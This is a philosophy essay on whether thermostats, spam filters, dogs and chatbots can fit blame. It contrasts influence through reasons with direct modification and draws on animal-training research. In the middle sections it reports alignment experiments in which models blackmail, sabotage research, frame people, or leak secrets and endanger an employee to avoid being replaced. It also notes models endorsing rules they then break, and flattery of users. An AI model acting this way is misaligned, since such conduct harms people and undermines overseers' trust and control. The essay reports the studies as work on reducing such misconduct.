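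Blaming machines could still be unfair to people, because it may distract attention from a designer or company that is at fault. Altehenger and Menges reply that this concern can outweigh the reason for blaming the machine, and that in some cases no person or company will be blameworthy. They add that even when someone is blameworthy, a victim may need a show of solidarity on the spot, while the culprit is somewhere else. These answers are reasonable, but when a company knowingly sells a dangerous car, the first may just mean that people should blame the company.

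### Whether a correction button is blame

If clicking "not spam" counts as blaming the filter, "blame" seems to mean little more than "negative feedback". Altehenger and Menges already use the word broadly enough to cover calmly unfriending someone on social media. Replacing the staff-planning system also counts as blame, although it outwardly resembles returning a slow kettle to the shop.

They can say that the staff-planning system had the wrong priorities, whereas a kettle has none. But this reply relies heavily on their requirement that a system have at least minimal beliefs and goals. A thermostat has a temperature reading and a set point, and it operates a switch when the two differ. Anyone who wants to exclude it has to explain why a set point isn't a goal.

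A defender might compare "blame" with "teach". People teach dogs to sit and students to practise law, and nobody concludes that the word is empty. "Blame" could likewise cover everything from a click to a public denunciation, with demands for an apology only towards the upper end. However, saying that someone can teach a dog doesn't imply that the dog owes anyone anything, whereas calling something a fit target of blame usually suggests that resentment and demands for an explanation are in order. If those responses make sense only for some targets, there is still a special boundary, even though the defender no longer uses the word "blame" to mark it.

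Some evidence suggests that people draw such a boundary in practice. The Gradient describes an experiment by Kahn and colleagues (2012) in which people played an item-finding game judged by a robot called Robovie. Players had to find seven items, and the experimenters made sure everyone found more. Robovie, which the experimenters secretly controlled, insisted that each player had found only five. Many players were visibly annoyed and argued with it. Afterwards, 65 per cent held Robovie at least somewhat accountable, while none held a vending machine accountable and most held a human fully accountable.

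The players had no obvious reason to think that blame would improve Robovie's counting. They may have been responding to its apparent ability to make a judgement and defend it, which a vending machine lacks. The result covers only one robot, and 29 per cent of the players didn't believe it was acting entirely on its own. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people already hold things accountable simply because blame would improve them.

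### The AI systems already included

Under Arneson's definition, whether a product qualifies as a target of blame depends largely on how it responds to a complaint. If a reproach makes a chatbot more careful, the chatbot qualifies for the length of the conversation, or for longer if it keeps notes. A user could therefore lengthen or shorten that period by changing the chatbot's memory setting. A face-recognition system that takes in only photographs doesn't qualify, even if its maker could easily retrain it.

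Other machines do better by Gogoshin's standard of reliable behaviour. In 2021 she gave self-driving cars as an example of machines that could already operate fairly reliably in morally significant situations, and a car can do that without registering anyone's anger. Altehenger and Menges's argument also covers the car, along with any other system that has minimal beliefs and goals, whether or not it learns from blame. An ordinary spam filter probably meets neither standard, and it meets Arneson's only if clicking "not spam" counts as blaming it.

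## Influence through reasons and direct modification

A forward-looking theorist can exclude the spam filter by adding that something is a fit target of blame only if blame improves it by giving it a reason to behave differently. A person who stops lying after a reproach has usually understood something, which is not true of a repaired thermostat. Direct modification, such as giving a person drugs or editing a model's weights, changes a system by working on its mechanism, so it would not count, however good the results. The condition requires a clear distinction between giving a reason and working on a mechanism, but companies now train language models in ways that are hard to classify as either.

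### The objective attitude

Strawson's lecture contains the best-known description of dealing with someone without reasoning with them. To take the objective attitude towards a man is to see him as someone to manage, treat, cure or train, or perhaps just to avoid. The attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Strawson adds that you can fight such a man, and even negotiate with him, but you can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

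Suppose a patient with advanced dementia accuses a nurse of stealing his watch. She doesn't dispute it. She helps him look for the watch, changes the subject, and asks the doctor whether his evening medication is making him suspicious. If another nurse accused her of the same thing, she would be angry and demand to know what he had seen.

Strawson noticed that people also take this attitude towards ordinary adults, whether for policy, out of curiosity or to rest from the strain of involvement. A woman who knows that her boss is generous after lunch may wait until two o'clock to ask for a pay rise. She is managing him even though he can follow an argument, whereas a thermostat can only be managed.

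Forward-looking blame can itself look like managing someone, because the blamer chooses a reproach for its effects. The new condition offers an answer. A doctor who wants her patient to quit smoking may pick the argument most likely to persuade him. If the argument is sound and she leaves him to judge it, she is aiming at an effect and reasoning with him at the same time.

### Settling a question

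In *Reflection and Responsibility*, Hieronymi (2013) draws a similar contrast within a single person. Many philosophers think people are responsible for their actions because they can step back, reflect on themselves and change what they don't like. Hieronymi objects that people control ordinary things in the same way, by deciding how a thing should be and then making it that way. People are responsible in this way for a misbehaving dog, an untidy flat or worn brakes, because these things are theirs to look after. But looking after them takes action, so this kind of responsibility presupposes responsibility for actions and can't explain it.

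Hieronymi proposes instead that someone who acts intentionally has settled for herself the question of whether to do that thing. Other people can then ask for her reasons, a point Hieronymi takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. "No particular reason" is an acceptable answer, just as "none" is an acceptable answer to "How much money is in your pocket?" Someone who says "I didn't know I was doing it" rejects the question, like someone who says he has no pockets.

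Nobody can settle such a question just because it would be useful to have settled it. Hieronymi imagines a man who doesn't want to marry, but whose partner cares far more about his intention to marry than about the wedding. He would gladly have the intention if he never had to go through with it, but he can't form it, because only reasons for marrying would do. He could still work on his own mind much as he works on his brakes, perhaps by spending his weekends with happily married friends and avoiding his divorced brother, in the hope that the intention will come.

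Hieronymi writes about responsibility for oneself, but the contrast can be extended to how people influence one another. An argument gives someone something to consider in settling a question, while a drug changes him without his settling anything. This suggests defining an intervention as influence through reasons if it presents a consideration, the target takes that consideration to count for or against doing something, and this explains the change in what the target does.

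### From an argument to brain surgery

A man drives home from the pub every Friday after four pints. His sister could argue with him about how much four pints slow a driver's reactions, and he could check her figures and decide whether they are a reason to take the bus. She could also reproach him by saying that there are children on that road and he knows it. If he then leaves the car at home because of the children, or because he can't bear her disapproval, he is acting on a reason, even though Gogoshin calls the sting of disapproval a non-moral one.

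The definition doesn't exclude threats either. If the sister says she will report him to the police, he treats the likely loss of his licence as a reason not to drive. The definition therefore distinguishes blame from direct modification but not from threats, and a theorist who wants to distinguish it from threats as well has to say which reasons matter. This would not have troubled Smart, who included threats among his own examples of influence.

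Suppose a court makes the man wear a shock collar that goes off whenever he gets into the driver's seat with alcohol on his breath. At first he may stay out of the car because he expects the shock, so the collar works as an automatic threat. After a few months he may flinch at the car door without thinking, and he would still flinch if a technician showed him that she had removed the battery. If he had only been obeying a threat, he would have gone back to driving after drinking once he knew the battery was gone. Checking whether the behavior outlasts the threat is a useful but imperfect test, because habits that people form for good reasons can also outlast those reasons.

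In 1981, the philosopher of law Herbert Morris discussed an evil-tasting pill that would instantly give people an aversion to acting violently. He raised it against theories on which reform justifies punishment, since someone who cares only about reform has no obvious objection to the pill. A version for drunk drivers would make the thought of driving after a drink disgusting. Its taste might give a driver a reason to avoid a second dose, but the pill doesn't change him through that reason, and it gives him no other. Permanence doesn't distinguish the pill from reproach, since a mild pill might leave an aversion that he could overcome, and one terrible reproach can stay with someone for life.

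A pill that made him hallucinate, in detail, being hit by a drunk driver would be harder to classify. Suppose he says afterwards that he had never understood what he was risking, and he stops driving drunk because he now counts the danger to other people against it. If a road safety film had done the same, we would readily say that it gave him a reason. The main difference is that he couldn't look away from the hallucination or doubt it while it lasted.

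A surgeon who destroys the tissue behind a patient's craving gives him no reason. But suppose she removes a tumour that was making a patient reckless, and he now worries about his sister's figures, which he used to laugh at. The operation has made him more open to reasons without giving him one. So how someone brings about a change doesn't determine whether the person ends up more open to reasons.

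### Reasons are causes too

The sister's argument reaches her brother as sound waves, and it can keep him off the road only by changing his brain. Since Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), most philosophers have accepted that a person's reasons can cause what he does. If so, the sister and the surgeon both alter a brain by physical means, though the sister does so less precisely. A forward-looking theorist can't reply that the pill causes a change while the argument leaves the brother free, because the theory is supposed to work even if earlier causes determine everything.

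The usual reply is that the content of the reason has to explain the change, a test that the thermostat with a microphone fails. If the sister had complained about his cooking in the same tone of voice, he would not have left the car at home, but he might well have done so if she had made the point about the children in a letter.

Another of Davidson's examples shows that content isn't quite enough. A climber holding another man on a rope realises that he could save himself by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the man falls. What the climber thought explains what happened, yet he didn't let go *for* that reason. In Hieronymi's terms, he never settled the question of whether to let go. Davidson despaired of saying in causal terms exactly what the difference is, so a theorist who relies on the difference has to leave it partly unexplained.

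The theorist needs this extra requirement to exclude the spam filter. Moving an invoice out of the spam folder changes different word counts from moving a newsletter out, so the content of the correction explains the change. But the filter doesn't weigh the correction against anything or reject it as a mistake.

Someone who cares only about better behaviour may ask why it matters how it is brought about. One answer is that people often blame the wrong person. Suppose the man's wife was driving his car that Friday. If his sister reproaches him, he can tell her so, and she will probably apologise. The aversion pill would work on him just as well as on a guilty man. Influence through reasons gives the target a chance to correct the blamer, an advantage that a forward-looking theorist can recognise. This makes excluding direct modification less arbitrary, but it doesn't explain what would be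 missing if the pill went only to guilty people.

### Criticism, memory and ratings

Ways of changing what a language model does differ in how much of a critic's reason reaches the model. Criticism within a conversation is the closest to giving a person a reason. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a hotel near a conference centre and gets one across the city. She replies that it is forty minutes away and that she uses a wheelchair, and the chatbot suggests a closer hotel with step-free access. An equally cross complaint about the price would probably have produced a cheaper hotel, so the content of the complaint explains the change.

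Chatbots don't always change their answers in response to reasons. They tend to flatter their users, and may abandon a correct answer because the user sounds annoyed. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, partly to address such flattery. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask the model to argue from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it expects them to like it.

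A chatbot's own account of why it changed its answer is weak evidence, since language models often give explanations that don't match how they reached a decision (*Self-CTRL*, 2026). Varying the complaint and checking whether the answer changes with it is more reliable.

Some products save notes from one conversation and add them to the text of later ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes new sections of the Model Spec on how the model should use past chats and memories. A note that the user has a wheelchair works in the same way as her original complaint, like a reminder written on someone's hand. A stored memory counts as influence through reasons if the original criticism did and the note preserves the reason. A note reading only "suggest hotels near the venue" gives the instruction without the reason.

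If this kind of influence were enough for fitness, chatbots would already be fit targets of their users' blame. Many people will find that nearly as hard to accept as blaming the filter.

A user conveys much less of her reason when she clicks a thumbs-down button. A company can collect many such ratings, train a separate preference model to predict which answers people like, and use its scores to adjust the chatbot's weights. The user's complaint becomes a lower score, which could be the same whether the hotel was too far away or the reply was rude. Nobody has given the chatbot her reason for the rating. Training on ratings is therefore direct modification, much like clicking the filter's "not spam" button, but on a larger scale.

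### Training on examples

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is affected by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen texts. They tested it with fictional dilemmas in which it could serve its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, the version they started with, did so in 22 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. Choosing the transcripts by a preference model's scores worked even less well.

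Examples of this kind show what to do without explaining why. A trainee who watches an experienced nurse may work out why she does things in a certain order, or he may just copy the order. Training on examples alone is direct modification, even if the model happens to learn the right general idea.

### Training on explanations

Kutasov and colleagues got much better results by training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values. This reduced the misconduct rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) reduced it to about 1 per cent. They matched that with only 3 million tokens of quite different text, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. In another experiment, they used documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants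 Claude to have) and stories about well-behaved AI. Blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

An explanation can also determine what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on documents that explained a preference for certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preference to valuing affordable things, and the other's attributed it to favoring American things. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the "affordable" copy preferred cheaper things in areas such as art and fashion, while the "American" copy took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

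The method also worked on more serious behaviour. Li and colleagues gave two Qwen models the opportunity to leak company secrets or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. Teaching the models the reasons for good conduct and then training them on examples reduced harmful choices from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in the other, far more than either stage did alone.

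In a further comparison, adding explanations to a set of rules and adding more detailed rules both helped, but explanations did more to stop the models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify harm. In one model, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent with explanations, and to 12 per cent with the extra rules.

Companies already write their guidance with such training in mind. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a version that explains the company's intentions and its reasons for them, and Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the company's test, whereas the earlier Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time. This improvement can't be attributed to explanations alone, because Anthropic also improved other parts of its training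 and trained two of the newer models on dilemmas like those in the test.

OpenAI has moved some way in the same direction. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it announced that it had reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The aim is for models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against both following instructions only literally and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. He still regards the Spec as a set of rules for action, in contrast to Claude's constitution, which emphasises character. Constantin reports that OpenAI is testing new ways to teach the values and admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. OpenAI hasn't published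 results from those methods.

Other experiments suggest that a model can learn an explanation without acting on it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about a charter of egalitarian rules for assigning trading ships. They then trained it on examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When they changed 2 per cent of the examples to favour profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, however, the model still endorsed the charter about as readily as before. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a related failure, in which the effects of training a model on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after later training in reasoning.

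Further training can narrow the gap between what a model endorses and what it does. *Self-CTRL* describes a method that brought models' responses to safety-relevant requests closer to their own stated rules without making them refuse more than they should.

Even when training on explanations works, it isn't much like persuasion. The content of the explanation matters, as the cheese experiment shows, but the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the text more probable whether or not its reasons are good. Training included no step at which the "American" copy could reject a taste for cream cheese as a poor basis for a view on economic policy.

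Kutasov and colleagues mention that putting an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved answers in the training data lowered the rate of misconduct further, even though the model learned the opposite of what it was instructed to do. This is apparently because the instruction makes the model more likely to misbehave, which gives the training more to correct.

Training a model on explanations is best classed as direct modification that may leave the model more open to reasons, as removing the tumour did for the drunk driver. Early upbringing is similar in some ways, since small children absorb many reasons before they can judge them. If a user later points out that an action would hurt someone, and the trained model changes course because of that, the user has influenced it through a reason, even though the training that made this possible was direct modification.

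### Editing weights and activations

Developers can also change a model without giving it anything to read. In 2024 Anthropic identified a pattern in Claude's activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened the pattern, Claude brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. This is a clear case of direct modification, like brain surgery, because nobody had given Claude a reason to talk about bridges.

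Baines and colleagues combined editing with training in a technique they call grafting. They trained one version of a model on the charter documents, worked out how its weights had changed, and added those changes to another version that had never processed the documents. After further training, the grafted model sometimes quoted the charter word for word while working through a choice, then chose the more profitable option anyway. The content of the documents explains the quotations, even though nobody had shown them to the version that received the graft.

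## Training animals as the case in between

A woman comes home to find the kitchen bin tipped over and her dog under the table. She points at the mess and says, "What have you done?", and the dog lowers its head and looks away. Many owners would say that she has accused the dog and that it knows it did wrong. She hasn't drugged it or operated on it, but it isn't clear that she has given it a reason either. Whether she has blamed it depends partly on what the dog understands, and psychologists have tested some of that.

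### Reward and punishment

Dogs learn from scolding mainly through operant conditioning, in which the consequences of a behaviour make an animal more or less likely to repeat it. Reinforcement makes a behaviour more likely and punishment makes it less likely. Either can be "positive", meaning that the trainer adds something, or "negative", meaning that the trainer takes something away. A treat for sitting is positive reinforcement. Pulling up on the collar until the dog sits is negative reinforcement, because the pressure stops when it obeys. Turning away from a dog that jumps up is negative punishment, because the dog loses attention. Yelling at a dog is positive punishment, and Vieira de Castro, Fuchs and colleagues (2020), in *Does training method matter?*, put it in the same category as slaps, leash jerks and electric shocks.

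Psychologists define reinforcement and punishment by their effects. If a man yells at his dog for barking, and the dog enjoys the attention and barks more, he has reinforced the barking, whatever he intended. Blame is different, because a reproach that only makes someone behave worse is still a reproach. Schlick's idea of punishment as education describes what happens to a punished dog very well, but that doesn't make it a good description of blame.

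Delay weakens both punishment and reward in this kind of learning. Solomon (1964) reviewed the laboratory evidence in *Punishment* and reported that the later punishment comes after an act, the less it suppresses the habit. In the more recent *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior*, rats tolerated stronger shocks when the shocks came late. In *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, rats pressed a lever less than half as often once the reward arrived two seconds late.

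An animal without language has to rely mostly on timing to connect a consequence with the action that caused it. If a dog empties the bin at three and its owner shouts at it when she comes home at six, the dog may connect the shouting with greeting her at the door. A person can learn in December that a remark he made in June was hurtful, because someone can use words to identify the remark.

Punishment also teaches an animal what to avoid without teaching it why. Solomon mentions puppies in his laboratory that were swatted with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets. When horsemeat was the only food available, they would starve rather than eat it. But a child told not to eat a cake because it is for his grandmother's birthday will eat it if there is no other food in the house for days. He knows the reason for the rule, so he can tell when the rule no longer matters.

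### The guilty look

The psychologist Alexandra Horowitz (2009) tested whether a dog's "guilty look" is related to guilt. The owners of 14 dogs told them not to eat a treat and left the room. In some trials the dog then ate the treat, and in others the experimenter took it away. When the owners came back, they were told, sometimes falsely, whether their dog had obeyed. They scolded the dogs they believed had disobeyed and greeted the others warmly.

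The dogs looked no guiltier when they had eaten the treat than when they hadn't. They looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, and the effect was strongest in obedient dogs whose owners scolded them by mistake. Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs’ ‘guilty look’ influenced …?*, suggest that the disobedient dogs may have expected a scolding and so been less frightened by it. If so, these dogs had learned that eating the treat leads to trouble, which they could do without thinking it was wrong.

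Owners often insist that the guilty look appears before they have found anything wrong. Ostojić and colleagues tested this with 96 dogs, whose owners came back, stayed neutral for ten seconds and then guessed whether the dog had eaten the forbidden food. Of the 48 owners whose dogs had eaten it, 26 guessed that it had, as did 26 of the 48 whose dogs had not. In an earlier study by Hecht and colleagues (2012), owners guessed better than chance, but most of them could have relied on how their dog had behaved in a trial run.

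These results don't prove that dogs never look guilty unprompted. As Ostojić and colleagues point out, the experimenter's presence may have made the dogs forget the command, and when a dog hesitated, the experimenter tapped the floor beside the food, which the dog may have taken as permission. Still, the evidence suggests that the woman with the overturned bin would have seen much the same lowered head if the cat had knocked it over. The dog registers her anger but probably not what she is accusing it of, so it can't let her know if she is blaming the wrong animal.

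### Whether scolding is worth it

Vieira de Castro and colleagues compared 92 dogs from seven training schools around Porto. Three schools used only rewards, two used some unpleasant methods and two relied on them heavily. In films of up to 15 minutes per session, dogs from the harshest schools licked their lips, a common sign of stress, an average of about 56 times, compared with 4 for dogs from the reward schools. Among the smaller group of dogs with usable saliva samples, the stress hormone cortisol rose after training at the harshest schools but not at the reward schools.

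The researchers also tested the dogs' mood away from the schools. Each dog learned that a bowl on one side of a room held sausage and a bowl on the other side was empty. The researchers then measured how quickly it approached a bowl placed somewhere in between. Dogs from the harshest schools were slower, which the researchers interpret as pessimism. However, these dogs were slower to reach every bowl, including the one they knew held sausage, so they may just have been more hesitant. A later comparison of 50 matched pairs supports the pessimism interpretation better. According to *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks*, a systematic review, dogs whose owners used two or more harsh methods were slower particularly at the in-between positions.

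Harsh methods don't seem to produce more obedient dogs either. China, Mills and Cooper (2020), in *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars*, studied 63 dogs with problems such as chasing sheep. Dogs whose trainers relied on rewards came at the first call 82.5 per cent of the time. The figure was 71 per cent for dogs trained with electric collars and 72.4 per cent for dogs that the same trainers taught without shocks. Dogs in all three groups rarely ignored a command altogether, and did so at about the same rate.

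Neither study assigned dogs at random to reward-based or harsh trainers, so better trainers may explain some of the difference. Critics also objected in print that China and colleagues had not measured long-term results, and Cooper, Mills and China (2021) replied to this and other complaints in *Response*. None of these studies tested scolding separately from leash jerks and shocks. The evidence still gives a forward-looking theorist good reason to recommend treats over shouting, but Campbell's dog remains a counterexample because it improves after a scolding, even if a treat would have worked better.

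### Animals that help

Animal behaviour involves more than conditioning. Delon describes a dog in Chile that wove through highway traffic to drag an injured dog to safety, and an elephant called Grace that tried to help the dying matriarch of another family. Such stories are hard to interpret because nobody varied the circumstances to find out what the animal was responding to.

Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason (2011) did vary them, using rats. They put a rat in an arena with its cagemate, which was trapped in a narrow tube that only the free rat could open. Over twelve days, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the tube. In comparison conditions, such as an empty tube or one containing a toy rat, only 5 of 40 did. Rats that could also open a tube of chocolate chips usually opened both, and often left some chocolate for the cagemate.

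The free rats may have wanted company more than to help. Bartal and colleagues found that rats kept opening the door even when it released the cagemate into a separate space. But Silberberg and colleagues (2014) found that rats rarely learned to open the door if doing so had never led to contact. The experiments show that a companion's situation can lead a rat to act, but not whether the companion's distress is the reason.

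### Good motives without responsibility

The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks that some animals act for moral reasons even though they are not responsible for what they do. He thinks an animal's emotion can have moral content even if the animal has no moral concepts. If the Chilean dog was upset by its companion's suffering, and the suffering really was bad, then the dog's distress was a correct response to something that mattered morally. Rowlands calls such an animal a moral subject. A moral agent also understands and can evaluate what it does, which dogs can do only to a tiny extent, if at all.

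This gives a forward-looking theorist a plausible way to classify the dog. It can act well or badly from real concern or the lack of it, but it can't understand criticism. Delon doubts that this position is stable. On one prominent theory, people are responsible for an act if it expresses good will, ill will or indifference. If the dog's concern for its companion is good will, the dog is responsible for the rescue on that theory. An animal capable of proper concern could presumably also fail to show it. Delon concludes that animals are either more responsible or less moral than Rowlands thinks.

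Rowlands can avoid this by rejecting the theory, and the guilty-look experiments suggest a reason to do so. Being moved by another animal's pain is a different ability from understanding a complaint about one's behavior, and there is much better evidence that animals have the first than the second.

Delon also warns that treating wolves or coyotes as wrongdoers might make farmers treat them even worse, because people tend to give less weight to the interests of an animal they see as having a harmful disposition. On a forward-looking theory, this risk is a direct reason not to blame the animals.

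### Play and work

Behdadi thinks that young children and some animals take part in responsibility practices, and bases much of the argument about dogs on how they play. A dog that bites too hard may stop and bow before the game resumes, and other dogs may avoid one that keeps playing roughly. As Delon explains, Behdadi compares these exchanges to asking for an explanation, offering an excuse or acknowledging a fault. If the comparison is right, dogs hold one another to account, and the dog in the park is an appropriate target of another dog's annoyance.

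It is less clear that this makes the dog a fit target of its owner's blame. Delon points out that dogs and people have different norms, and what counts as a reason for one may not for the other. A dog may have a rule against biting hard in play but no rule that corresponds to human ownership of a lamb chop. He allows that the trust between people and their pets might provide enough common ground for blame, which is close to the view of the animal trainer and writer Vicki Hearne.

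In *Adam's Task* (1986), Hearne defended the way trainers talk about dogs and horses in moral terms. She thought that psychologists who speak only of stimulus and response miss what makes training work. In her view, a command presupposes a relationship in which the trainer has earned the authority to give it and the animal can make demands in return. Guide dogs, for example, learn to disobey an order to cross when a car is coming. If a handler scolds the dog for refusing and then hears the car go past, the handler has made the mistake.

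Hearne's account explains why correcting a working dog can feel like more than conditioning, since the dog has a job and someone relies on it. But the standards the dog has to meet are those of the job. A guide dog that lets its handler walk into a kerb has done its work badly, and nobody needs to think it has wronged the handler. Hearne also defended firm physical corrections, but the later evidence on stress counts against them, and the relationship she valued may not need them. *Improving dog training methods* mentions a study in which dogs trained with rewards tended to be more consistently secure in their attachment to their owners.

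### Dogs and chatbots

Altehenger and Menges attribute beliefs and goals, in a minimal sense, to toddlers, many animals and many existing AI systems, and they leave open whether any of these can be blameworthy. Having such states therefore doesn't separate dogs from machines, though the two differ in other, more important ways.

A dog feels fear when someone shouts at it, whereas Altehenger and Menges think that current AI systems probably have no conscious experiences. A dog also has one continuous life, so scolding it on Monday can keep it out of the bin on Tuesday. A chatbot may be holding thousands of conversations at once, and a reproach in one usually makes no difference to the rest. The dog also has a stake in the relationship, because it depends on its owner for food and company. It is hard to say what a chatbot loses if a user closes her account after an argument with it.

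The chatbot's great advantage is language. A user can quote a sentence it wrote an hour earlier and say what was wrong with it, so she doesn't have to correct the chatbot the moment it errs. The chatbot can also state the principles its developer trained it on and apply them to her complaint, though a model can endorse a principle and then act against it, as the experiment with the shipping charter showed.

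A chatbot's apology may be no better evidence than a dog's guilty look. To test this with Horowitz's design, a researcher could accuse a chatbot of errors it had made and errors it hadn't, and compare the responses. If it apologised equally in both cases, it would be responding to the user's displeasure, as the dogs apparently did. If it rechecked a sum and replied that the answer had been right, it would be responding to the accusation. Chatbots can do this, but not reliably, because they tend to flatter users.

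Whether a chatbot should be excused as the dog is depends on why people excuse the dog. If they are right to excuse it because it can't understand the accusation, a chatbot that can check and dispute a charge doesn't have the same excuse. If they excuse it for some other reason, such as its inability to see that the chops belong to anyone, the chatbot's case has to be considered separately. The dog has feelings and is loyal, yet people still excuse it, so its case gives no reason to think that feeling or loyalty is enough to make something a fit target of blame.

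### What Campbell's dog shows

Campbell's example counts against a theory on which anything that punishment educates is responsible, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that anything blame improves is an appropriate target of blame. The dog probably improves because it hears an angry voice at the right moment. Its master could recite a shopping list in the same tone as the dog reached for the chops and get much the same result. A theorist can therefore say that the dog is sensitive to anger but not to blame, which is more convincing than denying that it has motives.

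On this reply, a target must understand the accusation to register blame. A critic may ask why someone who cares about effects should insist on that. The animal experiments suggest that understanding has large practical advantages, so the requirement has a purpose besides excluding dogs. A target that understands the accusation can learn from a reproach that comes months late, and can tell when a rule no longer has a point, which Solomon's puppies couldn't do. It can also object when it is innocent.

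A theorist who excludes dogs from blame because they can't understand the charge against them will need a different reason, and one that is harder to defend, to exclude a chatbot that can.

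## Reasons-responsiveness

A forward-looking theorist can also require that the target of blame already be reasons-responsive, meaning that it can recognise reasons and act on them. A chatbot that can understand an accusation may still lack this capacity, for instance if it would have backed down just as readily had the accusation been false.

The best-known account of reasons-responsiveness is in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They discuss responsibility for particular acts and don't justify blame by its effects. But a forward-looking theorist can borrow their condition by saying that something is a fit target of blame only if it usually responds to reasons in the way they describe.

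### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza start from an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones is deciding whether to do something while a man called Black secretly watches for any sign that he will decide against it. If Black saw one, he would interfere with Jones's thinking to make him do it. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones seems responsible even though he couldn't have done anything else.

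The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is awkward for a simple test of reasons-responsiveness, because with Black in the background Jones would have done the same thing whatever the reasons were. Fischer and Ravizza therefore test the mechanism, the process that actually leads to the action. Without Black, Jones's ordinary deliberation could have led him to a different choice. In their terms, an agent has guidance control of an action when it comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism.

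Responsiveness has two parts. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the ability to turn them into choices and actions. A man who knows he should see a dentist but keeps putting it off is more receptive than reactive.

A strongly responsive mechanism would lead the agent to recognise and act on any sufficient reason to do otherwise, which is too much to require for responsibility. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, describe Thomas, who leaves a friend stranded at the airport because one of his favourite films is on television. He knows he ought to go. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, Thomas would be excused because he ignored a good reason, and so would nearly everyone who knowingly does wrong.

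A weakly responsive mechanism needs only one possible situation in which the agent would recognise a sufficient reason and act on it. This standard is too easy to meet, because the one situation may be bizarre. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* mentions a shoplifter who meets it but doesn't seem responsible on that basis. Adding more situations doesn't necessarily help, because the agent may be responding to things that aren't good reasons. The philosopher Michael McKenna imagines a woman whose willingness to help a man depends on whether he is wearing a Yankees cap, has just sung a Beatles song or smells of garlic.

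Fischer and Ravizza settle on moderate responsiveness, which requires much more receptivity than reactivity. The agent must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate the pattern with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. If she would see that $5 million is too much to pay but not that $6 million is, she hasn't understood why $5 million is too much.

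Fischer and Ravizza require only one possible situation for reactivity, because they think that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to all of them. Coates and Swenson's Marcia also fails to turn up at the airport, but she is depressed and has trouble getting off the couch. She would have left her flat to collect a million dollars or escape a fire, so she meets the standard. McKenna would require more than one such situation. Marcia's ability to escape a fire is weak evidence that she could have left to keep a promise.

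### Changing the reasons

Suppose a thermostat is heating a house, a simple spam filter is about to junk a message, a dog is about to eat its owner's chops, and a chatbot is recommending a hotel. The table shows what each would probably do if the situation changed.

| Change | Thermostat | Spam filter | Dog | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar reason | The room is warm enough: turns the heating off | The user has rescued many similar messages: delivers it | The owner, who has scolded it before, walks in: leaves the chops | The user mentions her wheelchair: finds a hotel with step-free access |
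| A misleading cue | Someone puts a lamp beside it: turns the heating off in a cold room | A fraudster adds words common in ordinary mail: delivers the fraud | The owner reads a shopping list in an angry voice: leaves the chops | The user asks "Are you sure?" about a good choice: usually keeps it, sometimes switches |
| An unfamiliar reason | The family is away for a month: keeps heating | The message contains a code the user needs today: junks it | The vet has forbidden pork: eats the chops | The hotel has closed for repairs: suggests another |
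| A moral reason | The boiler is leaking fumes into the flat next door: keeps heating | The message is a friend's plea for help: junks it | The chops are a sick man's only meal: eats them | The user wants a room from which to spy on his ex-wife: usually refuses |

A bare counterfactual test requires only some possible situation in which there is good reason to behave differently and the thing does so. All four pass this test on the first row. The theorist could require the thing to *recognise* the reason, but would then have to explain why a temperature sensor doesn't recognise cold.

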